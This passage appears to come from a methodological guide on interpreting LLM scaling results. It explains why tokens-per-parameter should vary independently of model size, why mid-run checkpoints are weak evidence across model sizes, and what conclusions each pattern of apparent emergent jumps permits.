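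The amount of training text should also vary independently of model size. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) studied ladders in which every model gets the same number of tokens per parameter. Size and text then rise together, and the fit can't reliably separate their effects. Designs that varied the ratio predicted held-out models better in 97.3% of comparisons. The models had only 5 to 77 million parameters, but the problem applies to any family whose training text always grows with model size. You can't tell from the scores whether a threshold lies in the number of parameters or in the amount of text.

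### Checkpoints from the middle of a run

A developer with three models and 60 checkpoints of each (copies saved partway through training) could plot 180 scores, but those scores would still cover only three sizes and three seeds. If one run happened not to learn a skill, all its later checkpoints may share that failure, and plotting them all would make a chance result look like a well-measured trend.

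An unfinished run also differs from a smaller finished one. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which improves the model, so a checkpoint taken halfway through is typically worse than a model whose schedule was planned for that amount of text. When Lourie and colleagues let the learning rate decay for each budget in their small models, the squared error of their scaling law on a larger model fell by 98%. Released models have usually also had post-training, which mid-run checkpoints lack.

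Choshen and colleagues, by contrast, found that including mid-run checkpoints made their forecasts of loss substantially more accurate than using only the end of training, as long as they dropped the earliest checkpoints, such as those from the first 10 billion tokens. Many families in their collection have only a few finished models, so even imperfect extra data points may have helped them estimate the effect of training text.

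The two findings are compatible if checkpoints and separate runs measure different things. Checkpoints show how one model changes as it trains on more text, and Du and colleagues used them to find their loss threshold. But one model's checkpoints are weak evidence of how a model of another size would perform. Wen and colleagues also found that test scores can change sharply between neighbouring checkpoints.

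### What each pattern allows us to conclude

| Observed pattern | Strongest conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| A large rise between two sizes, with nothing between them | The larger model is better, and the average slope is steep. The shape of the rise is unknown. |
| Several models at the floor, then one high score | The score leaves the floor somewhere before the high-scoring model. A steep S-curve and a threshold both fit. |
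| Uneven steps that differ by less than their sampling error | The data are compatible with a constant slope in log-odds. |
| A new intermediate model scores between its neighbours | The rise isn't one step across the whole gap. A smaller step may remain on either side. |
| A jump that disappears under a continuous score for the same skill | The scoring rule produced most of the sharpness. |
| A jump that remains under continuous scores and across many seeds | The ability changes sharply with scale under this training recipe. |
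| Some seeds succeed and others fail at the same size | Scale affects the chance of learning the skill, and one run per size can't locate a threshold. |
| A jump in a released family whose training details are unknown | Something changed between the two models. Size is one candidate. |
| A forecast published in advance proves accurate | The rise was predictable over that range. A threshold could still lie beyond it. |
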